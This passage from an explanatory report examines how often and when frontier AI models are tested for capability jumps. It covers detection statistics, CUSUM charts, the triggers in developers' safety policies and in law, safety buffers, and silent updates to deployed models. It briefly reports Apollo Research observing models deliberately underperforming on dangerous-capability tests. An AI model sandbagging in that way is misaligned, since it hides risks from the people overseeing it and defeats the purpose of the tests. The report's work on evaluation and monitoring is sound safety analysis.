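Reusing questions helps less when comparing a model with its successor, because more answers change between right and wrong. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 across questions, Miller's formula for paired comparisons halves the variance of the difference. The limit scales with the square root of that variance, so for 500 questions it falls only from 6.1 points to about 4.3. Averaging several answers to each question removes some of the remaining noise. For typical pairs of models on a 164-question test, *Measuring all the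 noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the smallest detectable difference at about 8 points with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 points with averaging as well.

Reusing questions also creates a risk of contamination, where a model does well because it has seen the questions before. The risk is small for a model that is no longer being trained, since answering questions doesn't change it. It is greater when each test involves a newly trained model, because the questions may have entered its training data or the developer may have tuned the model to them. A reasonable compromise is to keep a private set of questions for paired comparisons and add some fresh ones each time. If the score rises only on the old questions, memorisation is a more likely explanation than a jump in capability.

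### False alarms from repeated tests

Suppose a tester runs a fresh test every week, compares it with a well-established baseline and reports a change whenever the difference is significant at the 5% level. If the model never changes, the tester should expect 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Quarterly tests would give 0.2 false alarms a year and a 19% chance of at least one. With 20 independent benchmarks, weekly testing would give a false alarm about once a week.

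A stricter limit reduces false alarms but makes smaller jumps harder to detect. To bring the chance of any false alarm in a year down to about 5%, each weekly test can have only a 0.1% chance of one. On 500 questions with a well-established baseline, this raises the score difference needed to trigger an alarm from 4.3 points to 7.2.

Alternatively, the tester can repeat a test immediately with new questions when the result is surprising, and report a change only if both results show a change in the same direction. Chance alone would produce such a pair of results about once in 15 years of weekly testing, and the repeats would add only two or three runs a year. A real jump would have to be detected twice, so an 80% chance of detection would fall to 64%. Repeating the test also won't expose a fault in the scoring software, which would affect both runs.

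### Adding up small differences

Checking each result separately wastes information. Four slightly high scores in a row can be good evidence of a change even if none is remarkable alone. The *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, combines such evidence. According to the lecture notes *SPC slides 7*, the chart keeps a running total of deviations from a target and signals when the total becomes too large.

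*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, describes how to detect a rise using a running total. The tester expresses each score as the number of standard errors above the baseline, subtracts an allowance *k*, and adds the result to the total. If the total falls below zero, the tester resets it to zero. If it exceeds a limit *h*, the tester raises an alarm. *k* is usually half the smallest change worth detecting quickly, measured in standard errors.

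In this invented example, the baseline is 60%, the standard error is 2.2 points, *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 4. The model's true accuracy jumps to 63.3% between the fourth and fifth tests:

| Test | Score | Standard errors above baseline | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 58.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 62.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 59.4 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 63.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 62.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
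| 7 | 65.0 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 63.4 | 1.5 | 4.6 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the fourth test after the jump. None of the scores reaches 66.6, three standard errors above the baseline, which is a common limit for charts that check one result at a time. The total was last at zero on test 4, so the change probably happened soon after. The average of the later scores, 63.65, is an estimate of the new level.

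Raising *h* makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. *XCHART Statement*, a software manual from the SAS Institute, gives the average number of tests before an alarm when *k* is 0.5:

| Limit *h* | No change (false alarm) | Jump of 1 standard error | Jump of 2 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 117.6 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 335.4 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 930.9 | 10.4 | 4.0 |

Raising *h* from 3 to 5 cuts the rate of false alarms to about an eighth and adds only four tests to the delay in detecting the smaller jump. With *h* at 4, a weekly tester would get a false alarm about once in six years and detect a jump of 2.2 points in about eight weeks. A monthly tester would need the same number of tests, so detection would take about eight months.

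CUSUM is best for small, lasting changes. A chart that checks each result against a limit of three standard errors takes 44 tests on average to detect a jump of one standard error, compared with about 10 for a CUSUM that detects changes in both directions with *h* at 5. For a jump of three standard errors, the simpler chart is slightly faster, taking 2 tests instead of 2.6. According to the textbook, people often run both together.

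The method also has strong theoretical support. *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) proposed simple rules that approach the best possible performance as false alarms become rarer. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) proved that no rule with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case average delay than Page's rule. The proof assumes that the tester knows how scores are distributed before and after the change, which is rarely true of AI tests.

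Most of this research fixes the rate of false alarms and then minimises the delay. *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* (Mei, 2006) considers fixing the delay and minimising false alarms instead. This may suit safety testing better, since a developer may know how quickly it must respond to a dangerous jump but not how many false alarms it can accept.

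### CUSUM in AI evaluation

Researchers have begun to use CUSUM on AI systems, but none of the work described here uses it to detect a jump in capability between successive models. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses it within a single answer, to detect when a model's written reasoning moves from uncertainty to confidence. It also shows that CUSUM's running total equals the largest total from any possible starting point, so nobody has to guess when the change began.

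*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) comes closer to repeated testing. It tracks a gap between demographic groups over 30 observations covering three versions of a model, and raises an alert when the accumulated excess becomes too large. The researchers simulated the observations and chose the size of the change, so the exercise shows how the procedure works but not how well it works on real models.

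*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) looked for gradual decline during long conversations, with less encouraging results. The researchers developed their rules on GPT-4o mini, then applied them unchanged to two other models. CUSUM detected the decline in only 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold on a different measure detected it in 11 and 16, but also gave false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations in which nothing had changed.

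The researchers had set up these conversations so that the only decline was the one they introduced. In ordinary conversations, performance fell from the first turn, so there was no stable period to compare with. A tester who starts a CUSUM while a model's capability is already changing has the same problem. Settings that work for one model may fail on the next, so each new model may need its own baseline and standard error.

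### Looking at any time

Within a single test, the chance of a false alarm also rises well above 5% if the tester watches the results come in and stops as soon as they look significant. The ordinary calculation assumes that the tester fixed the number of questions in advance and looked at the results only once.

Recent methods let testers check results as often as they like without weakening the statistical guarantees. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences, which are ranges for the model's accuracy that keep their stated reliability across all of these checks. The tester can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes, which measure the accumulating evidence against a hypothesis. In a 5% test, the tester can reject the hypothesis whenever the evidence reaches 1/0.05 = 20, and the chance of ever rejecting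 a true hypothesis is at most 5%.

An e-process works like a series of fair bets. Suppose a tester starts with a stake of 1 and goes through the flipped answers in a paired comparison, each time betting a fifth of the current stake that the flip is an improvement. The stake grows by 20% if it is and shrinks by 20% if it isn't. If the model hasn't changed, these bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. With 35 improvements in 50 flips, the stake reaches about 21. A test that looked only once, at the end, would need 32 improvements, so in this example the tester can look at any time and needs only about three more improvements.

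A single e-process is a poor alarm for testing over years. Its stake may shrink almost to nothing during a long period without change, and then take a long time to recover after a real jump. *E-detectors* (2022) deals with this by combining many e-processes. According to the review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), each one tests for a change at a different date, and the combination controls the average time to a false alarm, as CUSUM does. Unlike the standard CUSUM, the combination doesn't require the tester to know the exact distribution of scores.

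These methods also suit tests where testers choose each question after seeing the previous answer, as they do when trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops tests that stay valid even if neither the questions nor the stopping point is fixed in advance.

### A model of dangerous-capability testing

So far, we have assumed that tests measure the right ability, but with noise. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model tests that can fail to reveal an ability at all. They place danger on a single scale and assume that tests can be ordered by the level of danger they detect. Their estimate of a system's danger is the highest level that any test reveals. They also assume no false positives, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

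The main quantity in the model is *test sensitivity*, the rate at which tests detect danger at a given level. It may be high for mild dangers, which evaluators have studied for years, and low for severe ones. If the true level is *y* and sensitivity has the same value *r* throughout, the chance that the estimate falls at least *g* units short is

e^(−*r* × *g*).

The average shortfall settles near 1/*r*, where *r* is the sensitivity. The estimate is half a unit too low on average with a sensitivity of 2, and two units too low with a sensitivity of 0.5. If sensitivity varies, we add up the sensitivity over the range between the estimate and the true level.

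In Bova and colleagues' main example, danger rises by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, and the danger threshold is 5. Their stronger set of tests is four times as sensitive as the weaker set, and sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. On average, the stronger tests detect that a system has crossed the threshold 0.5 steps after it does so, and the weaker tests take 1.5 steps. The weaker tests have just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether.

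The results get worse when sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests. The weaker set then misses the crossing about 40% of the time, and the stronger set about 10%, because it usually detects the danger between levels 5 and 6. If the threshold is above the level where sensitivity drops, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

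Concentrating tests on severe dangers can delay detection. When Bova and colleagues reversed the sensitivities, so that there was little testing below level 6, the estimate fell far behind before the system reached the threshold, and detection came about one step later than with consistent testing. They recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers.

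Testing more often helps less in this model than one might expect. Bova and colleagues assume that a test gives the same result until somebody changes it, so new information comes only from tests for levels the system has just reached. If danger rises by one unit a year, the weaker set of tests detects the crossing about 18 months late. Moving from quarterly to weekly testing would shorten the average wait for the next test by only about six weeks.

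Such tests can also miss a jump. If a system jumps from just below the threshold to three units above it, tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 have a 22% chance of missing everything in that range. Repeating the same tests the next week would give the same result.

In the model, testing could also get worse without anyone noticing. If competition leads companies to spend less on new tests, existing tests may keep the estimate accurate for a while. Once systems become more capable than those tests can measure, the shortfall grows quickly. Bova and colleagues warn that this is especially dangerous if the earlier accuracy has convinced people they understand the risks.

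The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for real systems. Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research, but found it hard to work out how sensitive those evaluations were. They accept that real tests can produce false positives and that several dangers may matter in combination. The model is therefore more useful for comparing ways to spend a testing budget than for predicting how late a real warning would be.

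### When the test misses the ability every time

More frequent testing helps when each test has a separate chance of detecting the ability. If a monthly test detects an ability half the time and its misses are independent, at least one of six tests will almost certainly detect it. But if the test misses for the same reason each time, running it six times is no better than running it once.

A test can miss a change in capability because of *saturation*, where models already get nearly everything right. A model that scores 98% can gain at most 2 percentage points, so a small improvement and a large one may produce the same score. Faulty questions can also hide an ability. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used mathematics test, contain errors. When researchers removed them, the model DeepSeek-R1 moved from ninth to second place out of eleven. Repeating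 the original test would have left it near the bottom.

Tests can also miss a capability because of poor elicitation, which means failing to bring out what a model can do. According to Bova and colleagues, METR expected its results for OpenAI's o1 to be underestimates because it had little time to improve the software that lets the model act as an agent. Apollo Research also observed models deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities. A model that does this consistently would get the same low score however often it was tested.

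A test may also cover the wrong tasks. Truong and colleagues cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which about 22% lacked a definition of what they measured. If none of the questions require an ability, a jump in that ability won't affect the score, however many questions there are.

Testers can look for these problems with a *positive control*, a case where they already know the change is real. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts earlier work in which Kaplan used such controls. For a capability test, the control could be a model trained to have the ability. If its score doesn't rise, the tester needs to fix the test before deciding how often to run it.

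## Writing a test schedule into safety policies and law

A test helps only if someone runs it at the right time, so safety policies and laws set *triggers*, conditions under which a developer must test a model or report on it. Most triggers depend on elapsed time, growth in computing resources, or an event such as a release.

### What each trigger misses

A rule that requires testing at fixed intervals, such as every six months, is easy for outsiders to check and covers capability gains from any source. However, the interval does not depend on how fast models are changing, so it is the same whether a developer makes a small update or trains a far larger model between tests.

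Rules based on computing resources usually refer to *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. If a developer doubles its training compute and also uses an algorithm that is twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. Such a rule requires more frequent tests when the developer scales up faster. However, it misses gains in capability that need little extra training, and outsiders can't easily check the estimate used to adjust for algorithms. The rule is also fairly coarse, because under the spacing rule for model sizes, tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute can show that an improvement was gradual only if it was spread over a 64-fold rise.

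Rules based on events require a test when a company releases a new model to the public or gives a model a new tool. They can miss models that only the company's staff use, and somebody has to decide which changes are big enough to require a test.

Suppose a developer tests its best model on 1 January and connects it to a tool for running code on 1 February. On 1 May it finishes a new model with five times the effective compute, which its staff use until the public release on 1 September. A rule requiring tests every six months would catch both changes on 1 July, five months after the tool was added and two months after the new model was finished. A rule requiring a test at each fourfold increase in effective compute would catch the new model before training ended but miss the tool. A rule requiring tests for releases and new tools would catch the tool immediately but would not catch the new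 model until staff had used it for four months. A policy that requires a test whenever any of the three conditions applies would catch both changes without delay.

Small changes can also add up without triggering a test. Suppose the rule requires a test after any gain of at least 5 points, and the developer makes five updates that add 2 points each. The developer never has to test if it compares each update with the previous one, but has to test at the third update if it compares each with the last model it tested fully. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses the safer comparison, with "the last checkpoint subject to a critical capability assessment". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* similarly compares a new release's compute with that of the last version that had a published safety report.

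### How Anthropic's rule changed

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. The policy set rules for systems that nobody had built yet, which Anthropic admitted involved some "building the airplane while flying it". The company would test its models at every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It wanted the tests to give a warning while a model had at most a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

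Testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute uses up most of a sixfold buffer. The remaining factor of 1.5 has to cover growth while the tests are run, errors in the results and any jump in capability. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute rises ninefold. If that takes a year and the tests take a month, growth during testing uses up a factor of 1.2 and leaves 1.25 for errors and jumps. At the same pace, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the three-month limit on the time between tests would usually come first.

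In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy in its first year. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late and reported that the extra time improved their quality. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict a buffer with its methods. It judged the risk minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need numerical predictions later.

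Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect the same month and extended the interval. It required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or "six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". *Post-training* is the training that follows a model's main run and shapes its skills and behaviour. According to the policy's change log, the three-month interval had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing". The policy also dropped the sixfold buffer.

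This is one company's account of its own difficulties, but it is plausible, since repeating a rushed test usually repeats its mistakes. Still, rather than lengthen the interval for all its testing, Anthropic could have kept quick automated tests every three months and done the slower work twice a year.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, the main commitment on timing is to "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." These reports cover the company's models, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. The timing rules no longer mention any multiple of effective compute, and they schedule reports rather than tests.

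Each report describes the situation as of a *coverage date*, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Suppose Anthropic publishes one report on 31 January with a coverage date of 1 January, and the next on 31 July. A change on 2 January could then go unreported for almost seven months.

To shorten such delays, Anthropic has promised a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It has promised the same when it has an internal model with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The analysis of an internal model is due "within 30 days of determining" that the model meets this description, so the time Anthropic takes to decide doesn't count. If staff start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic makes its decision on 15 April, the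 analysis is due on 15 May, 75 days after use began.

Triggers that depend on a company's judgement can also create bad incentives. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic itself argued that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. They think the new reports make Anthropic more transparent, but point out that the company still largely assesses itself. A fixed date has the advantage that a report is due even if nobody has admitted that a model is dangerous.

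### When developers have to test

Google carries out a full assessment "prior to the first external deployment" of a new frontier model. It compares the model with *critical capability levels*, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google fully assesses later versions only if they have "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and it believes these could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

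To decide whether a model needs a full assessment, Google checks various versions of it as each finishes a post-training run. It looks at how they were made and how they do on general benchmarks, and it may add light versions of its tests for dangerous abilities. This reserves the slow, expensive assessment for models that seem to have changed, but it could miss a dangerous ability that improves without much effect on general benchmarks. Google may also skip the full assessment for low-risk deployments, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers.

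Meta uses test results to decide when further tests are needed. For cybersecurity, it first gives the model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower and needs no further tests for that rating. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" and doesn't deploy it until it has finished more realistic tests. This rule is sensible because slow testing then delays deployment instead of leaving a risk unexamined. Meta also typically repeats its evaluations "as a Frontier AI model nears or completes training".

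OpenAI once had a tighter compute trigger than Anthropic's. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The April 2025 version focused on deployments instead, covering new frontier models, significant changes in how existing models were deployed, and updates with unexpectedly large gains. It also covered AI agents used only by OpenAI's staff, if they were a substantial advance on earlier systems.

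The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to combining all the kinds of trigger. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to run lighter evaluations at suitable points during a model's life, which they may define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses while answering) or the tools a model can use. Signatories choose the actual values, so two companies could both follow the code while testing at very different intervals.

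California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, leaves even more to the developer. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The law does not set a test interval, so anyone who wants to know when a company must run its tests has to read that company's framework.

### When they have to report, and to whom

Google, Meta and OpenAI mostly tie testing to deployment, so a company that releases models often may produce frequent results, while one that keeps its best model private may produce few. Regular reporting matters more for private models. Williams and Freund mention two legal reporting duties: the quarterly reports on catastrophic risk under SB 53 and the safety and security reports under the EU code.

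SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The developer must also publish a report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A quarterly summary cannot reveal a change that the developer has not tested for, because the law requires only a summary of the assessments that exist.

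Under the EU code, companies report to the European Commission's AI Office before they put a model on the EU market. They also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. Since these reports are about models on the market, the regulator might not learn of a jump in an internal model's capability until the company is about to release the model.

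Meta's framework addresses sudden changes most directly. The company assesses the risks of internal use "regularly" and gives the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate". It also promises "expedited updates if we identify any unprecedentedly rapid increase in capabilities". Meta needs regular earlier measurements to tell whether an increase is unprecedented, but the framework sets no interval for them. Meta even says that one way to lose control of AI is for new capabilities to emerge faster than a company can evaluate them.

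Google's commitments for internal use apply only to models that have reached certain capability levels. Once a model might be able to get round basic oversight, Google carries out "periodic" risk assessments that include high-risk internal uses. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share information with governments where that would help. Google doesn't specify a number of days for either commitment.

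External review can add to the reporting lag. When Anthropic sends a Risk Report to outside reviewers, it asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. Evaluators who already have access to the company could learn of a change sooner. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

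### How large a safety buffer to keep

A developer needs time to react before a model becomes dangerous, so it should act at a lower score than the one it fears. The *safety buffer* is the gap between those two scores. The worst case is a model that scores just below the level for action. Nobody will see another result until the next test has taken place and its result has reached the people who can act, and the model may keep improving throughout. The buffer therefore has to be at least

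rate of progress × (test interval + reporting lag) + allowance for measurement error + largest jump to be tolerated.

If safeguards take time to put in place, the lag should include that time too. Google describes much the same idea in words. It designs its "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

Suppose the best models gain 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the recent rate, and the lag is one month. With quarterly tests, four months can pass between one test and the result of the next, so the first term is 15 × 4/12 = 5 points. With half-yearly tests, it is 15 × 7/12 = 8.75 points.

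For measurement error, let us allow 2 points. A possible guide to the jump allowance is Claude Mythos Preview, which was about 7 months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Seven months of progress would be nearly 9 points at the assumed rate, although a different index may behave differently. With these figures, the buffers are:

| Test interval | Progress before the next result | Error allowance | Jump allowance | Safety buffer | Longest wait to learn of a jump |
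|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.5 | 2 | 9 | 13.5 | 2 months |
| Three months | 5 | 2 | 9 | 16 | 4 months |
| Six months | 8.75 | 2 | 9 | 19.75 | 7 months |
| One year | 16.25 | 2 | 9 | 27.25 | 13 months |

Moving from half-yearly to monthly tests reduces the first term by 71% but the whole buffer by only about a third. The jump allowance stays the same because a jump can happen right after any test. Suppose danger begins at 170 and a model at 164 jumps by 9 points overnight. A developer that tests daily will find out the next day, but the model will already be at 173. To have safeguards in place beforehand, the developer would have had to act at 161 or below.

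More frequent tests reduce how long a dangerous model is in use before anyone knows it is dangerous. If a jump larger than the buffer allows for takes a model past the danger level, the developer might not find out for seven months with half-yearly tests, but would find out within two months with monthly tests. A developer can therefore use the buffer to prepare for jumps of a chosen size and frequent tests to limit the harm from larger ones.

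The first term also depends on a forecast of progress up to the next test. If progress doubles to 30 points a year, quarterly tests need 10 points instead of 5. The developer could return to 5 points by testing monthly. At 60 points a year, however, the one-month lag alone would use up 5 points, so the developer would have to shorten the lag or start acting at a lower score. Google allows for testing more often or adjusting its alert thresholds if "the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate".

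The error allowance also has to cover poor elicitation, such as when Anthropic left step-by-step reasoning out of some evaluations. If better prompting would have raised the score by 6 points, a 2-point allowance is too small.

No calculation can settle how large the jump allowance should be, because a history without large jumps doesn't prove that one can't happen. A larger allowance is safer but requires safeguards earlier. With yearly tests, the buffer in the table equals nearly 22 months of progress, so the developer would need safeguards that long before it expected the danger. Testing more often shortens the buffer, but only up to a point. To shorten it further, the developer would have to accept the risk of a jump larger than the allowance.

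### Approximate continuity

Whether a small jump allowance is reasonable depends partly on how smoothly AI progresses. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume *approximate continuity*, meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps relative to inputs such as compute, research effort and data. They do not assume the same about calendar time, because the inputs might start to grow very quickly, for example if AI systems take over much of the research.

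If capability rises with inputs such as effective compute, developers should schedule tests by those inputs. Suppose a model's score rises 5 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. Testing at every fourfold increase then limits the gain between tests to about 3 points, whether the increase takes a year or a week. If developers test every six months instead, the gain between tests depends on how fast effective compute grows. It is 2.4 points if effective compute grows ninefold in a year, but 5 points if it grows a hundredfold.

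Gains after the main training run make this argument harder to apply. Reasoning models improved partly because developers trained them to use more computing power on each answer. If a developer lets a model use ten times as much inference compute, the model's capability may rise a lot while its training compute stays the same. This is consistent with approximate continuity, because inference compute is also an input, but a trigger based on training compute alone will miss the change. A better rule would also require a new test when inference compute rises by a set multiple.

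Post-training presents a similar problem on a smaller scale. It may greatly improve a model while adding little to the total training compute. The developer could count post-training resources separately, or convert the improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced it. But the conversion requires measuring the improvement first, so it can't help decide when to measure. Anthropic's original three-month rule and Google's checks after each post-training run avoid this problem.

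Tools are the strongest counterexample to the idea that new capabilities require much more compute, data or research. A developer might connect a model to a code interpreter in an afternoon, with almost none of these, and the model could then complete tasks that were impossible before. Engineers may have put years of work into the tool, but that work wouldn't show up in the developer's own figures. Testing after specific events is therefore more useful here than testing when those figures rise. Meta's framework, for example, requires a new safety report when changes such as new tools, agent software or kinds of input materially increase a released model's capabilities in the risk areas it covers.

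Users may find better prompts or build better software around a model months after its release, and the developer may not know. Google tries to anticipate this by testing models with the additional software and inference compute that people are likely to use. If it guesses well, later improvements by users should use up less of the buffer. It can't anticipate every method, so a time limit is still useful for models that the developer has not changed.

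Approximate continuity also concerns general capabilities, so particular abilities could still appear abruptly, as some did in small language models during training. One limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists for its own risk assessment is that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A developer therefore needs a larger jump allowance for a specific danger such as hacking than for an average over many benchmarks.

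The assumption that capabilities improve gradually with compute supports using input triggers as the main way to schedule tests during training, when a developer can measure compute closely. After training, events and elapsed time have to trigger more of the tests. Input triggers also need small enough steps between tests. If a company trains its next model with a hundred times the compute and tests it only at the end, it gets no warning, even if progress is gradual relative to compute.

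### Testing more often as a training run grows

A developer can get some of that warning by testing during the training run, and testing more often once the model reaches unfamiliar levels of capability. Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposed exponentially shortening the intervals between tests as a new model approaches the performance of the best existing one. He noted that developers at the time sometimes tested early in training or at steady intervals, but few seemed to test practical abilities during a run.

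Hillebrandt proposes that a developer with a new algorithm or dataset first train a model with far less compute than the current best model used, then pause and measure both its loss and its practical abilities. If the small model does far better than expected, a full-sized run might produce a large jump in capability, and the developer can stop before paying for it. During the full run, automatic tests would become more frequent, and training would stop if they detected a discontinuity or suggested that the model would far surpass existing ones.

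While a new model is weaker than existing ones, its abilities are unlikely to pose a new danger, and tests mostly help establish a trend. Once it surpasses them, each additional day of training could bring an ability that no earlier model had.

However, a run may reach that point early. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days on the same hardware and uses four times the compute of the previous model. It passes the previous model's compute on day 25. If its algorithm is also twice as efficient, it passes the previous model's effective compute on day 13. Increasing the frequency of tests only towards the end of the run would therefore be too late.

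For the same reason, rearranging a fixed number of tests does little to shorten the gaps between them. In a 100-day training run, ten evenly spaced tests would be 10 days apart. If the developer runs one on day 25 and spreads the other nine over the remaining 75 days, the gap shrinks only to 8.3 days. Testing every two days after day 25 would take 38 tests, and pausing training for half a day per test would add 19 days to the run. The developer could instead test saved checkpoints while training continues, but if each test took three days, the model would have trained for three more days before the result arrived.

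Many of these tests would have to be quick and automatic, and quick tests can miss changes in capability. Loss is quick to measure, but Hillebrandt points out that practical abilities can lag behind it, and that some appear only late in training. A small preliminary run may therefore give false reassurance. Checkpoints also have not had the post-training that might bring out an ability, so a developer who finds nothing unusual during the main run still has to test the finished model.

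An automatic rule would also cause many unnecessary stops. If each of the 38 tests has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm during the run is about 86%. Hillebrandt suggests fixing the overall false alarm rate in advance and using statistical methods that account for repeated testing.

A more practical rule would be to pause the run after an alarm and repeat the test on fresh questions, using checkpoints from before and after the apparent jump. The developer would resume training if the difference disappeared. If it remained, the developer would run the full set of tests for dangerous abilities before continuing. If each repeat took half a day, the false alarms would add about a day to a 100-day run.

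## Watching a deployed model for unannounced changes

Even thorough testing before release may not predict how a model will behave a month later, because the system behind the model's name can keep changing. The company may retrain the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or store them with less numerical precision to save money. It may rewrite the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message, or route some requests to other servers or models. New serving software can also alter the answers. A change that the company doesn't tell users about is a *silent update*.

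### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In mid-2023, many users were convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same eight sets of tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with settings that kept randomness low. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | What the score counts | March | June |
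|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Opinion survey | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions | Questions answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Programming problems | Code that passes as written | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions that combine several facts | Exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |

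GPT-3.5 sometimes moved the other way. For example, its accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. To see how much of this could be chance, Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, whereas 27% of answers changed between the versions.

Many readers of the study concluded that GPT-4 was losing its abilities. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, objected that a model can have a capability without showing it in response to a particular prompt. Companies regularly fine-tune their chatbots, and this can change behaviour a great deal while leaving most capabilities intact.

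The essay also found faults in two of the tests. The first version of the prime-number test contained only primes. In the essay's own test of 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always labeled them prime and the June version almost always labeled them composite. A change in the model's usual guess had therefore looked like a collapse in mathematical ability. In the programming test, the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the marks stopped the code from running.

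Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the prime-number test, and the table shows the result of that version. GPT-4's accuracy still fell by 33 points, which seems to contradict the essay. The results probably differ because the two groups chose different composites. The essay's test excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range in which about 95% of composites have such a factor. The March model could apparently recognise these easier composites. The June model called nearly every number composite, which is correct for about half of a balanced test. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The later test therefore shows worse performance with that prompt, but it doesn't show that the model had lost the ability under every prompt.

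The conclusion for programming reversed once the researchers removed the extra text, with GPT-4's success rate rising from 52% in March to 70% in June. The test had only 50 problems, so this 18-point gain falls just short of significance at the 5% level if we treat the two runs as independent. James Zou, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

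Testing a model on two dates can show that its behaviour changed, but not when or in how many steps. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes the fall in runnable code as happening "without any version change", but this is a misreading, because OpenAI offered the two versions as separate, dated snapshots. Finding a silent update requires repeatedly testing the same model name.

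### Detecting a change from a single token

Running a full set of benchmarks every hour would be very expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day, but its developer stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day. A cheaper approach is to look for signs that the system has changed before measuring whether it has become better or worse.

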